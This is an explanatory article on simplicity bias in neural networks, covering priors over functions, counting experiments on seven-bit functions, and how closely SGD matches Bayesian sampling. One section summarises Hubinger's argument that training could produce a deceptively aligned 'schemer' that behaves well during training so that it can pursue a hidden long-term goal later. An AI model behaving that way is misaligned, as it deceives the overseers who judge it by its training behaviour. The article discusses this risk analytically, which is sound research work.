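# Simplicity bias in neural networks and what fills the inputs that training never reached

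## The inputs that training leaves undetermined, and the argument from simplicity

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns input numbers, such as the pixels of an image, into output numbers. Its many adjustable parameters, mostly the weights on the connections between its units, determine which output each input produces. Training searches for parameter values that give the right outputs on a set of examples. Large networks usually have far more parameters than examples, so many settings fit the examples perfectly, and those settings can give quite different outputs on other inputs. Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to end up with simple functions out of all the ones that fit. Some researchers think it explains why networks work on new data at all. Others have used it to predict what an AI system will do in situations that its training never included.

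The usual training method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). It measures the network's error on a few examples at a time, works out which way each parameter would have to move to reduce that error, and takes a small step that way. The total error, or loss, is

L(θ) = Σ ℓ(f_θ(x), y), summed over the pairs (x, y) in the training set S.

Here θ stands for all the parameters, f_θ is the function the network computes with them, and ℓ penalises the gap between the output for x and the correct label y. An input outside S does not appear in this sum. Its output usually still changes during training, because fitting the inputs in S changes parameters that all inputs share, but no term in the loss pushes that output towards one value over another.

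### A function of seven bits

When there are few possible inputs, we can count the functions that fit the training data. Mingard, Rees and colleagues trained networks on functions that take seven bits and return one bit in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), whose final version is titled *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025). Seven bits make 2^7 = 128 possible inputs. Each function is a table that assigns one of two outputs to each input, so there are 2^128 possible tables, about 3 × 10^38. Suppose training covers 64 of the inputs and the network gets all 64 right. The other 64 entries can be anything, so 2^64 tables, about 2 × 10^19, fit the training data with no error. Each way of filling in the remaining entries is a *completion*.

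Nearly all completions are useless for prediction. If some real function produced the labels, a completion picked uniformly at random has an even chance of being right on each untrained entry, so it gets about 32 of the 64 wrong. Only about one completion in 220 billion makes six errors or fewer. Mingard and colleagues ran an unbiased learner like this alongside their networks, and it did no better than chance, as expected. The networks did much better than chance when the function behind the labels was simple, and poorly when it was very complex.

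The mismatch grows with the size of the problem. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) describes a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible pairs and generalised to pairs it had not seen. The number of input-output mappings that fit all 992 examples has about 430 million digits. The share of those mappings that get even half of the test problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute.

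Networks can represent the bad completions. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who added a term to the loss that rewarded wrong answers on a set of validation examples. The resulting networks had near-perfect accuracy on the training set and chance-level accuracy on a separate test set, and their parameters were usually quite close to those of the good networks that ordinary SGD finds.

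So something besides fit to the data determines which function the network learns. *Deep learning as program synthesis* (Furman, 2026) gives an example. A small network learning addition modulo 113 first memorises its training pairs and fails on all others. Much later, when the training loss is already close to its minimum, it learns a trigonometric method that works on every pair. The memorised answers and the trigonometric method fit the training pairs equally well, so better fit can't explain the change. Whatever favours one function over another that fits the data equally well is called *inductive bias*.

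### Scattered gaps and missing blocks

Which inputs go untrained matters as well as how many. If the 64 training inputs are a random half of the table, the untrained inputs are scattered among them. Each untrained input has seven neighbours that differ from it by one bit, and training covers three or four of them on average.

Now suppose we write each bit as +1 or −1 and withhold every input whose first bit is −1. Training again covers 64 inputs and leaves 2^64 completions. The rules "return the second bit" and "return the first bit times the second bit" agree on all 64 trained inputs, where the first bit is +1, and disagree on all 64 withheld inputs. More data from the trained half would not help distinguish them. If the gaps were scattered instead, about 32 of the trained inputs would have −1 as their first bit, and any one of those would eliminate one of the two rules.

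Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, study missing blocks of this sort and put the ambiguity in general form. If a function f(x) fits the training data, then so does

f(x) + (1 − x₁)Δ(x)

for any function Δ whatsoever, because 1 − x₁ is zero wherever training looked. (They let functions take any real value, which makes the algebra cleaner.) In their words, "all bets are off" on the unseen part: nothing in the training gives an algorithm a reason to do well there. They add that training methods still have systematic preferences about how to fill it, and their experiments measure some of those.

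Test inputs usually come from the same source as the training inputs, so ordinary test scores are evidence about how a network handles scattered gaps between training inputs. A network can have an excellent test score and still be wrong on every input in a block missing from both sets.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Predicting which completion a network will land on takes a probability distribution over functions. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, set one up as follows. The *parameter-function map* takes a setting of the parameters, θ, to the function that the network then computes. Many settings compute the same function. Draw θ at random, from the sort of distribution that engineers use to initialise a network before training. The *prior* P(f) is the probability that the draw computes f:

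P(f) = ∫ 1[θ computes f] p(θ) dθ,

where p(θ) is the density of the random draw and the bracketed term is 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 when it is false. Loosely, P(f) is the share of parameter space that belongs to f.

The training data then enter through Bayes' rule:

P(f|S) = P(S|f) P(f) / P(S).

P(S|f), the *likelihood*, measures how well f accounts for the data. If the labels contain no noise and the network has to match all of them, it has only two possible values: 1 if f gets every training example right, and 0 if f gets any of them wrong. P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. So the *posterior* P(f|S) is zero for functions that don't fit, and for the rest it is P(f) divided by a constant. For any two completions f and g,

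P(f|S) / P(g|S) = P(f) / P(g).

We can picture this as repeatedly drawing parameters at random and discarding every draw that makes a mistake on the training set. If f and g both fit the training set and f was drawn a thousand times as often as g, then f is still a thousand times as common among the draws that remain. The data only eliminate functions, so any preference among those that remain comes from the prior. This is true whether the untrained inputs form a single block or are scattered, because the formula doesn't depend on where they lie.

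A learner with a flat prior also learns nothing about the untrained inputs. If all 2^128 tables start with equal probability, then after training on 64 entries the posterior is spread evenly over the 2^64 completions. This is the same as the unbiased learner, which makes 32 errors on average. A network that generalises must therefore have a very uneven prior, or a training method that differs greatly from random sampling.

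### What "simple" means here

The claim about networks is that their prior favours simple functions, where "simple" roughly means "has a short description". "Return the second bit" is a short description of a table with 128 entries, and so is "return +1 if most of the bits are +1". A table filled in by coin flips almost certainly has no description much shorter than the table itself. Simple functions are therefore rare. Fewer than 2^100 descriptions are under 100 bits long, so fewer than one table in 2^28 (about 270 million) can have one.

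The formal version is *Kolmogorov complexity*, K(f), the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f. No general procedure can calculate it, so experimenters use stand-ins, such as how far a compression algorithm can shrink the table.

If a function's simplicity is the length of its shortest description, it depends on the language of the description, and Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, is unsure when that dependence can safely be ignored. Carlsmith also warns against "trivial simplicity", which means calling a hypothesis simple because it is probable. On that usage, "networks favour simple functions" is true by definition and predicts nothing, so the claim needs a measure of simplicity that someone can apply without first looking at what networks do. Description length may not be the right measure. Belrose agrees that networks favour functions that are simple in some sense,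 but "would be shocked if it has anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity".

### The argument

With these pieces in place, the argument from simplicity has four premises.

1. Random parameters favour simple functions: P(f) falls steeply as the complexity of f rises.
2. SGD finds roughly the functions that random sampling would find, if one kept only the samples that fit the training set.
3. Conditioning on the training data leaves the preference for simple functions in force on the untrained inputs.
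4. A coherent policy, meaning behaviour on trained and untrained inputs alike that follows from one short rule or objective, is simpler as a whole function than the incoherent completions, whose outputs on the untrained inputs follow no rule shorter than a list of them.

Conclusion: training tends to fill the untrained inputs with a coherent extension of the behaviour that it fixed on the trained ones.

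Premise 1 goes back to *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2018), and others have since measured the prior directly in small networks. *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor* (Fink, 2026) proved that adding depth to one kind of layered system pushes its outputs towards simple functions, up to a point. Premise 2 is an empirical claim, and the 2020 paper by Mingard and colleagues is the main test of it. The argument depends heavily on this premise, since nobody trains a useful network by drawing parameters at random. Premise 3 is the algebra above, so it holds if the fit is exact and premise 2 is true.

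Premise 4 is the most doubtful. It depends on the words "as a whole function", as a parody from Belrose and Pope helps to show. They write that a network that overfits can do something very simple outside its training set, like returning a constant, whereas a network that generalises has to do something complicated there. Overfitting is therefore simpler, and SGD should tend to produce it. Since SGD mostly doesn't, they reject the whole style of argument. A defender of premise 4 can instead reply that "follow the rule on the training inputs and return a constant elsewhere" is not simple as a whole function, even though the constant part is. When the training inputs are a random scatter, the description has to record which inputs those were, at least wherever the rule and the constant disagree. If the rule is "return the second bit", it disagrees with the constant on 64 of the 128 inputs,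 and recording which of those 64 were in the training set takes about one bit each. The whole function then needs roughly 64 bits, which is about half as many as a table of coin flips but far more than the rule needs on its own.

That reply seems right for scattered gaps, but it is much weaker for a missing block of inputs. The rule "return the second bit if the first bit is +1, and otherwise return a constant" is short and consistent with the training data. It is also a coherent completion, so premise 4 as stated doesn't exclude it.

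A coherent completion may well be more probable than any given incoherent one, but in the seven-bit example there are roughly 2^64 incoherent completions. Whether the coherent one is more probable than all of them combined depends on how steeply P(f) falls with the complexity of f.

### Why it matters for AI safety

Some of the inputs that matter most for safety fall in whole blocks that training never reaches. Developers can't train an AI system on real opportunities to do irreversible damage and then correct it afterwards, so its behaviour in those situations has to come from training on other inputs. People have used the argument from simplicity to support opposite predictions about that behaviour.

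In the hopeful version of the argument, if acting as the developers intended is the short rule behind the training data, the network can be expected to follow the same rule on inputs that training left out. Belrose and Pope hold that deep learning has a strong bias towards networks that "generalize the way humans want", and that it would have little economic value otherwise. Belrose expects language models to generalise "pretty well to unseen domains", and attributes this to symmetries in the parameter-function map, where different parameter settings compute the same function.

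Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, begins from the same place and arrives somewhere much worse. Two systems that behave identically throughout training can differ afterwards, and only inductive bias settles which of them training produces. Hubinger's illustration is a classifier that learns from blue examples of one shape and red examples of another, and then gets the same shapes with the colours swapped. It could sort them by colour or by shape, since both rules fit the training data, and according to Hubinger it always goes by colour. Hubinger then cites the work of Mingard and colleagues as evidence that training may simply find the simplest function that fits, and argues that for a capable enough system this could be a strategic policy: pursue some long-term objective that is easy to specify, and behave well during training because that helps to achieve it later.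 Researchers call such a system a schemer, or deceptively aligned. (How much simplicity really favours schemers is a matter of dispute, and Carlsmith suspects that the advantage is very small.)

A scheming policy is coherent in the sense of premise 4, because a single objective makes it helpful in training and harmful later, even though the change would look inconsistent from outside. So someone could accept all four premises and still not know whether to expect the helpful system or the schemer. Similarly, "return the second bit" and "return the first bit times the second" are both coherent extensions of the same 64 training examples.

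## Why randomly chosen parameters mostly give simple functions

Premise 1 is about networks that nobody has trained yet. All the parameter settings that compute a function f make up a region of parameter space, and P(f) is the probability that a random draw lands there. According to the premise, these regions differ enormously in size, and the big ones belong to simple functions. (For yes-or-no functions we record a 1 when the network's output is above zero and a 0 otherwise.)

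### How a function gets its share of parameter space

Suppose a computer stores all the parameters as N bits. Suppose also that getting s of those bits right is enough to make the network compute f, whatever the other N − s bits are. Then at least 2^(N−s) of the 2^N settings compute f, so

P(f) ≥ 2^(N−s) / 2^N = 2^(−s).

If a function needs 20 particular bits, at least about one in a million parameter settings produce it. If it needs 40, the guaranteed share is only about one in a trillion. N cancels out, so adding parameters that can take any value without changing f doesn't reduce its share.

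*Why AI works* (Fink, 2026) gives a version of this that is small enough to count completely, using logic gates instead of weights. Two gates each take the same two bits, a and b, and a third gate takes their outputs. Each gate is a table with four one-bit entries, so there are 16 possible gates, and specifying all three takes 12 bits. That makes 4,096 settings but only 16 functions of a and b. "Always 1" and "always 0" each come from 680 settings, while XOR, which returns 1 when a and b differ, comes from 168. An equal split would give each function 256.

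If all four entries of the top gate are 1, the output is always 1 and the remaining eight bits can be anything. That accounts for 256 of the 680 settings. Getting XOR requires fixing at least eight bits, for example by making one of the lower gates XOR and having the top gate copy it. This leaves four bits free, so it accounts for only 16 settings. For both functions, the remaining settings come from arrangements that fix more bits. With one more layer of gates, the share of "always 1" rises from 17% to 25% and the share of XOR falls from 4.1% to 3.0%.

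But "return a" gets 168 settings, the same number as XOR, although most people would call "return a" simpler. In Fink's system, a function's probability depends only on how many 1s its table contains. So redundancy favours functions that a particular machine produces easily, and we need a further argument to show that those functions are simple in any general sense.

### From common to simple

Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018) give such an argument in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, working in the opposite direction, from high probability to short description. They state it for any map from inputs to outputs. For a network, the inputs are parameter settings and the outputs are functions.

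1. Given the map M and the size n of its input space, a short program can run through every parameter setting, work out which function each one computes, and tabulate P(f).
2. From this table the program can assign a code word to each function, with short words for common functions and long words for rare ones. A standard method gives f a word of about 1 − log₂ P(f) bits. A function that one setting in 1,000 computes gets about 11 bits.
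3. The program and the code word together describe f completely. Write K(f|M,n) for the length of the shortest description of f for someone who already has M and n. It can't be much longer than the code word, so P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f|M,n) + O(1)), where O(1) stands for a constant that doesn't depend on f.
4. If M has a short description of its own, having it in advance saves very little, and K(f|M,n) is close to K(f).

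Dingle and colleagues then replace K with a computable stand-in, K̃, and let two constants absorb the errors:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b).

The constants a and b depend on the map but not on f. Each extra bit of complexity lowers the upper bound on P(f) by a factor of 2^a. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) argues that any predictor someone can run corresponds to some computable measure of description length, so the claim includes the choice of K̃ and of the language behind it.

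The argument adapts Leonid Levin's 1974 theorem about universal computers running random programs. In Levin's setting, 2^(−K) is both an upper and a lower bound on the probability, up to a constant factor. Networks are not universal computers, and only the upper bound holds for them.

Dingle and colleagues require five things of a map, and Valle-Pérez and colleagues argue that networks satisfy all five:

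- The map has a much shorter description than a typical output. For a network the description is "read the parameters, put them into the architecture, evaluate it on every input". Its length grows with the logarithm of the number of input bits n, whereas a typical function of n bits takes 2^n bits to write down.
- There are many more parameter settings than functions. Otherwise no function could get much more than its equal share.
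- There are many possible functions, because very small systems behave erratically.
- The map is nonlinear, since linear maps show no bias towards any output. The map from weights to functions is clearly nonlinear.
- The map doesn't mostly produce pseudorandom outputs like the digits of π, which come from a short program but look random to a compression algorithm. Valle-Pérez and colleagues call this perhaps the least understood of the conditions. Their evidence for it is that they found no function with both high probability and high measured complexity.

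The bias towards simple outputs depends on the map itself being simple. Dingle and colleagues multiplied 32-bit strings by a matrix of random +1s and −1s and kept only the sign of each resulting number. Over half of the inputs mapped to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs. Yet these common outputs were no simpler than the rare ones, because they depended on the details of a matrix that has no short description. When they instead built the matrix by shifting one simple row along, a bias towards simple outputs appeared.

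This requirement may not hold for functions of seven bits, because a typical one takes 128 bits to write down and a program that evaluates a neural network is probably longer than that. Dingle and colleagues conjecture that their bound works well outside the range where they can prove it. For small networks, the bound is therefore a hypothesis that needs to be tested by measurement.

### Counting functions of seven bits

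Valle-Pérez and colleagues drew a network's parameters at random up to 10^10 times and counted how often each function came up. The network had seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each, and one output. ReLUs leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Mingard and colleagues later did the same with 10^8 draws for a network with ten layers of 40 tanh units each. Tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and +1.

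To measure complexity, both groups listed a function's outputs in order, from input 0000000 to input 1111111, which gives a string of 128 bits. The Lempel-Ziv compression algorithm adds an entry to a dictionary for each new pattern in the string, so a regular string produces few entries. The complexity score is the average number of entries from reading the string forward and backward, multiplied by log₂ 128 = 7.

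All the high-probability functions had low complexity scores, and the highest probability at each score fell roughly exponentially as the score rose. Valle-Pérez and colleagues saw similar patterns when they measured complexity by the size of a simplified logical formula, or by how often flipping one or two input bits changes the output. Switching between Gaussian and uniform parameter distributions made little difference.

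They also ranked the functions from most to least common. The function of rank r had a probability close to 1/(r ln 2^128), or about 1/(89r), with no constants to adjust. By that formula, the most common function takes about 1% of all draws, compared with a fraction of 3 × 10^−39 under a flat prior. If the formula holds all the way down to the last of the 2^128 functions, P(f) varies over 38 or 39 orders of magnitude, and both groups give figures of that size. But most of that range is extrapolated. With 10^10 draws, one can't measure probabilities below about 10^−10, and a function that comes up once may be much rarer than that, so the measured part of the curve covers ten orders of magnitude at most.

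Valle-Pérez and colleagues also tested a larger case, a four-layer convolutional network (the type used for images) that gave each of 1,000 photographs one of two labels. The same labelling of all 1,000 almost never comes up twice, so they could not estimate probabilities by counting. They instead used an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks. Across 250 random draws of the parameters, the more probable labellings were also simpler, meaning that fewer photographs were close to an input with a different label. This result agrees with the seven-bit one but is less direct.

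### Turning the bias down

The counts show that the functions that typical networks produce most often are simple. Mingard and colleagues varied the strength of this bias in tanh networks by drawing the weights from a Gaussian distribution and raising its standard deviation from 1 to 8.

When the weights of a tanh network are small, similar inputs stay similar from layer to layer, and the network tends to give them the same output. When the weights are large, most units sit near −1 or +1. A small difference between two inputs can then flip some units, and the next layer amplifies the difference. After enough layers, the two similar inputs look unrelated. Researchers call this the chaotic regime. In their preprint, Mingard and colleagues work out the extreme case, with infinitely many infinitely wide layers and weights that grow without limit. There the outputs for different inputs behave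 like independent coin flips, so every function of m inputs has the same probability, 2^(−m), and there is no bias toward simple functions.

A network can make each simple function far more probable than the average function and still almost never produce a simple one. For the ten-layer network with standard deviation 8, Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions are still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But the average probability is 3 × 10^−39, so each of the simplest functions turns up only about once in 30 trillion draws. Nearly all the other draws produce complex functions, because there are so many of them. At standard deviation 1, by contrast, the total probability is spread almost evenly over the levels of complexity.

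ReLU networks barely respond to the same change. Multiplying all the weights of a ReLU network by eight multiplies its output by some positive number, which doesn't change the sign, and only the sign counts here. This isn't quite exact, because each unit also adds a constant to its input.

After training, the networks with large weights did much worse on simple target functions, which makes it more plausible that the bias itself matters. The manipulation also shows that premise 1 can fail. Engineers don't normally use tanh networks with such large weights, but nothing about neural networks in general rules them out.

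### Simple functions that almost never appear

The bound is only an upper limit on a function's probability, so a simple function can still be very rare. Mingard and colleagues give an example with five input bits, a function whose 32 outputs are 1001 repeated eight times. It returns 1 when the last two input bits are equal. If we write the bits as +1 and −1, the function is just the product of those two bits, yet it never came up in 10^8 random draws.

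The network's prior may separate the completions "return the second bit" and "return the first bit times the second" by a far larger factor than their description lengths would imply. The two descriptions differ by only a few words in English, which would correspond to a modest difference in probability.

Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis (2020) give a partial reply in *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*. One can describe any parameter setting by naming the function it computes and giving its position in the list of settings that compute that function. If the function is simple and the list is short, the whole description is short. So functions that are both simple and rare come only from unusually regular parameter settings, and few settings are that regular. The functions that fall at least Δ bits below the ceiling have a combined probability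 of at most about 2^(−Δ+1), which is 0.2% for Δ = 10. The researchers checked this on a single-layer network and on the two-layer network from 2018, and the combined probabilities fell roughly as predicted.

The reply works for questions about what a typical random draw looks like, but it doesn't help someone who wants the probability of one particular function, such as a policy that an AI developer hopes for or fears. That function may be rare, and its short description wouldn't show this. Simple but rare outputs are common in other systems too, and *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* even treats an abundance of them as a sign of simplicity bias.

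How fast the ceiling falls is also uncertain. Hamzi and Dingle (2024), in *Simplicity bias, algorithmic probability, and the random logistic map*, distinguish three meanings of simplicity bias: a loose tendency for complex outputs to be rarer, a ceiling that falls exponentially at some rate, and a ceiling that falls at the predicted rate of a ≈ 1. In their own system, a standard equation from chaos theory with random noise added, the fitted rates were between 0.27 and 0.37. They suspect that too few samples or the noise itself may explain the low rates. The 2018 paper by Dingle and colleagues gives estimates of a from 0.13 to 0.60 for four systems outside machine learning. These numbers depend on how complexity is measured, and none of them comes from a neural network, but the rate matters a lot. If a function is 100 bits more complex, its ceiling is lower by a factor of 10^30 at a rate of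 1, and by a factor of a billion at a rate of 0.3.

### Where the bias comes from

The coding argument shows that if a map is biased, the bias favours simple outputs. A further gap, which its proponents acknowledge, is that it doesn't show that the map is biased at all, since a flat prior would also satisfy the bound.

Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) proved in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* that the bias exists for the simplest network, a perceptron. Their perceptron is a single unit that multiplies each input bit (0 or 1) by a weight, adds up the results and returns 1 if the total is above zero. Each weight is as likely to be negative as positive. Let t be the number of inputs, out of all 2^n possible inputs of n bits, for which the perceptron returns 1. Then every value of t from 0 to 2^n − 1 has the same probability, 2^(−n).

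We can check this by hand for two bits, with independent weights w₁ and w₂ from the same distribution. If both weights are negative, the perceptron always returns 0. If both are positive, it returns 1 whenever either bit is 1. Each of these cases has probability 1/4. If the signs differ, the function also depends on which weight is larger in size. "Return the first bit" needs w₁ positive, w₂ negative and w₁ larger in size, so it has probability 1/8, as do the three other functions that arise when the signs differ. Two conditions on the weights give a probability of 2^(−2) and three give 2^(−3), which is the redundancy argument with real weights. Adding the probabilities of the functions that return 1 on exactly t inputs gives 1/4 for each of t = 0, 1, 2 and 3, as the theorem requires.

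With seven bits, each value of t has probability 1/128. "Always 0" is the only function with t = 0, so its probability is 1/128. Seven functions output 1 for a single input, so they average 1/896 each. Far more functions have t near 64, so their average probability is much lower. The perceptron is thus biased towards functions with *low entropy*, meaning that nearly all their outputs are the same.

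A low-entropy function has a fairly short logical formula, since one can list the few inputs whose output differs from the rest. But many simple functions have high entropy. "Return the last bit" gives a 1 for half of its inputs, and the theorem by itself doesn't distinguish it from any other balanced function. When Mingard, Skalse and colleagues sampled perceptrons, the seven most common balanced functions were the ones that copy a single input bit. So there is a further bias towards simplicity at fixed entropy, but they measured it and did not prove it, and its strength depends on the distribution of the weights.

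The low-entropy result has an exception when the input bits are −1 and +1 and the perceptron has no constant term. Reversing every bit then reverses the sign of the total, so every function the perceptron computes is exactly balanced and a bias towards low entropy is impossible. The bias returns once the network has more layers or large enough constant terms.

### What depth does

Mingard, Skalse and colleagues proved that adding a layer to an infinitely wide ReLU network never raises the average entropy of a random function, and usually lowers it. If the constant terms are small, the proof applies only to networks that are already deep enough. As the number of layers goes to infinity, the functions "always 0" and "always 1" each approach a probability of one half.

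In narrower networks, adding the first two hidden layers has the opposite effect. Valle-Pérez and colleagues sampled networks with seven-bit inputs and up to eight hidden layers of 40 units. Going from no hidden layers to two made complex functions more common, probably because a network without hidden layers can't compute most of them. Beyond two layers, simple functions became more common again.

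Fink's exact results for logic gates show two separate effects of depth. Among the functions that are not constant, probability soon spreads almost evenly over the levels of complexity. The two constant functions eventually gain nearly all the probability, but this happens much more slowly. With six input bits, "always 1" has a probability of 0.001 after 9 layers, 0.056 after 27 and 0.3 after 81, and it reaches one half by 729. Fink measures complexity by the number of 1s in a function's truth table, so these results, like the perceptron theorem, are about entropy.

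More depth is therefore not always better, because a prior that puts all its probability on two constant functions is as useless for learning as a flat one. In tanh networks in the chaotic regime, each extra layer instead brings the prior closer to flat.

### Transformers and other architectures

Researchers cannot count functions in this way for a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, because it has too many possible inputs to list and two randomly drawn networks would practically never agree on all of them. They have to rely on summary measures of what a random network does, such as *sensitivity*, which is how often the output changes when a single input bit changes. Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) used sensitivity to study transformers and LSTMs, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time. According to Mingard and colleagues, Bhattamishra's group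 found that random networks compute functions with much lower sensitivity than functions picked at random, as others had found for fully connected networks.

Teney and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, also examined networks with random parameters. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) summarises their finding as an overwhelming share of parameter space going to functions of a characteristic complexity, which is often low. The level depends on how the network is built. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) cites the same work for the conclusion that activation functions, such as ReLU or tanh, are essential to the bias. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) mentions networks from 2025 whose designers chose special activation functions to produce a bias towards complexity instead. The tanh experiments had already shown that large weights can nearly remove the preference for simplicity,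 and apparently a different activation function can reverse it.

According to a theoretical result in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), choosing the network with the smallest weights that do the job is a strong prior for functions with short programs, with no random draw of parameters. This supports the general idea that small weights are enough for simple functions, but it isn't evidence for premise 1, because a preference for small weights has to come from the training method.

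For transformers, then, the direct evidence is mostly about sensitivity, and low sensitivity does not always go with a short description. Parity, the function that returns 1 when an odd number of input bits are 1, has a very short description but the highest possible sensitivity, since flipping any bit changes the answer. A function that returns 1 on a few thousand randomly chosen inputs out of billions has almost no sensitivity but a very long description. A bias toward low sensitivity in random transformers would favour the second function over parity, even though parity has a far shorter description, which is the kind of simplicity that matters for premise 1.

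## How closely gradient descent matches random sampling

Premise 2 is that SGD finds roughly the functions that random sampling would find. Mingard and colleagues tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (2020; journal version 2021).

### Two probabilities that need not agree

For each function f that fits the training set S, Mingard and colleagues compare the posterior P(f|S) with the probability that training ends at f:

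P_SGD(f|S) = ∫ P(SGD ends at f | it starts at θ₀) p(θ₀) dθ₀,

where θ₀ stands for the random starting parameters. P(f|S) depends on how much of parameter space computes f, and P_SGD(f|S) depends on how much of it leads to f when SGD starts there. If f were a lake, the first would be the area of the lake and the second the area of land that drains into it. A small lake can have a huge catchment, so nothing guarantees a match. Mingard and colleagues wouldn't expect one for an arbitrary learning method. They expect it for networks because the lakes differ in size by so many orders of magnitude that the catchments should roughly follow.

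Older theory offers another reason. Gradient descent with the right kind of random noise, run for long enough, visits parameter settings in proportion to their posterior probability. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) uses this fact to argue that posterior sampling is more likely to land in minima of the loss with more total posterior probability around them. SGD is already noisy because it computes each step from only a few examples. According to *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017), SGD with a constant step size eventually keeps moving around an optimum, and with suitable settings the parameters it visits approximate a posterior.

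But SGD's noise is stronger in some directions than in others, so the exact result doesn't hold. Mingard and colleagues also stopped most of their runs as soon as the network got every training example right, long before any steady pattern could form. They think evolution may be a better analogy. An evolving population tends to first reach the structures that the most genotypes produce, whether or not it would stay there in the long run.

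### Estimating the two probabilities

There are too many complete functions on images to count, so Mingard and colleagues treated a function as a list of labels for a small test set. With 100 test images and two possible labels, there are 2^100 such functions, or about 1.3 × 10^30, and all of them are compatible with a perfect score on the training set.

They estimated P_SGD(f|S) by brute force:

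1. Draw random starting weights.
2. Train until the network labels every training example correctly, then stop. Discard the run if it never gets there.
3. Record the network's labels on the test images.
4. Repeat this between 10,000 and a million times, and count how often each list of labels comes up.

They couldn't do the same for P(f|S), because a random draw essentially never fits 10,000 training examples. Instead they used the infinite-width approximation from the 2018 study of 1,000 photographs. In an infinitely wide network each output is the sum of endlessly many small random contributions, so the outputs on any set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution, called a *Gaussian process*. The architecture determines how strongly the outputs for any two inputs go together. Conditioning on the training labels y then takes only linear algebra. The average output for a new input x,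 for example, is

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y,

where K holds the covariances between training inputs, k(x) holds those between x and the training inputs, I is the identity matrix and σ² is a small allowance for imperfect fit. A similar formula gives the spread around the average. The researchers drew outputs for the test images from this distribution, turned positive numbers into one label and the rest into the other, and counted.

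This works when the loss is squared error. Cross-entropy, the more common loss for classification, needs a second approximation, which gets the relative probabilities about right but underestimates the absolute ones. To compensate, Mingard and colleagues multiplied their estimates by a constant, which was 3.59 for their main network but about 115,000 for an LSTM. So the cross-entropy comparisons can show that the two probabilities rise and fall together, but they are weak evidence that the two are equal.

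### Sorting digits into odd and even

In the main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units learned to tell odd from even handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. The researchers used 10,000 training images and 100 test images, and took a million samples by each method.

The trained networks got 1.88% of the test images wrong on average, and the sampled ones 1.61%. The two methods found 913 functions in common, which account for 97.70% of SGD's probability and 99.96% of the sampler's. For both methods, the same few tens of functions make up 90% of the total probability, and one function with a single error accounts for about half of it. The two methods' probabilities for these common functions usually agree within a factor of ten, whereas the average function has a probability of about 10^−30.

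The posterior also has to fall steeply as the number of test errors rises, and it does, because only about one function in 10^25 makes three errors or fewer, while more than half make between 47 and 53. Functions with fewer errors were simpler, by a measure that counts how many test images lie close to an image with the opposite label.

The agreement is impressive, but the figure of 10^30 makes it look more surprising than it is. Mingard and colleagues found that a few hard images caused most of the errors, and that errors on different images were roughly independent. Multiplying the images' error rates was enough to predict how often each function came up. Much of the agreement on functions therefore comes from agreement about how often each of a few ambiguous digits is misclassified.

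Errors on different images are more or less independent, so the experiment also hardly tests whether SGD and sampling would fill in missing blocks alike. In a missing block, one choice can determine many outputs at once, as when choosing between "return the second bit" and "return the first bit times the second" determines all 64 withheld outputs.

### Other data, and where the match is weaker

Mingard and colleagues repeated the comparison with convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), with an LSTM that judged whether film reviews were positive, and with a small set of radar measurements of the ionosphere. They also replaced plain SGD with the common variants Adam, Adagrad, Adadelta and RMSprop. The two probabilities were correlated in every case. In the most lopsided case, a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, both methods returned the same function more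 than 99% of the time.

The match was weaker in some settings. The table gives results for squared-error loss, where the researchers could sample the posterior directly. The last two columns show how much of each method's probability lies on functions that the other method also found.

| Task | Mean error, trained | Mean error, sampled | Share of training's probability | Share of sampling's probability |
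|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10,000 examples | 1.88% | 1.61% | 97.70% | 99.96% |
| MNIST, 20% of training labels randomised | 13.4% | 5.80% | 24.3% | 99.3% |
| Film reviews, LSTM | 5.22% | 5.04% | 77.0% | 54.1% |
| Ionosphere, 301 examples | 4.59% | 5.41% | 99.8% | 43.1% |

The film-review figures come from only 2,200 training runs, so a shortage of samples probably explains some of the missing overlap. The mismatch with randomised labels is harder to explain that way. Training still found nearly all the functions that the sampler produced most often, but three quarters of the training runs ended on functions that the sampler never produced, and training made more than twice as many errors. Small training sets had a similar effect. With 1,000 MNIST examples, the functions that sampling found accounted for only about 40% of the probability of the functions that Adagrad found.

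Mingard and colleagues attribute both failures to a less lopsided posterior. With bad labels or scarce data, differences in how much parameter space each function occupies no longer outweigh everything else that affects where SGD ends up. If that is right, how well premise 2 holds on a missing block depends on whether one completion dominates the posterior there. When several completions have similar probabilities, SGD's own biases could easily determine which one it finds.

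### What the choice of optimiser changes

Even where the match is good, the details of training shift the probability of finding each function. On MNIST with cross-entropy loss, training with Adam gave an error rate of 1.13% with a batch size of 32, 2.20% with 128 and 2.67% with 512. Quadrupling the learning rate at batch size 512 lowered the error rate to 2.14%, and the most common functions then had nearly the same probabilities as with 128. With squared error, larger batches did better.

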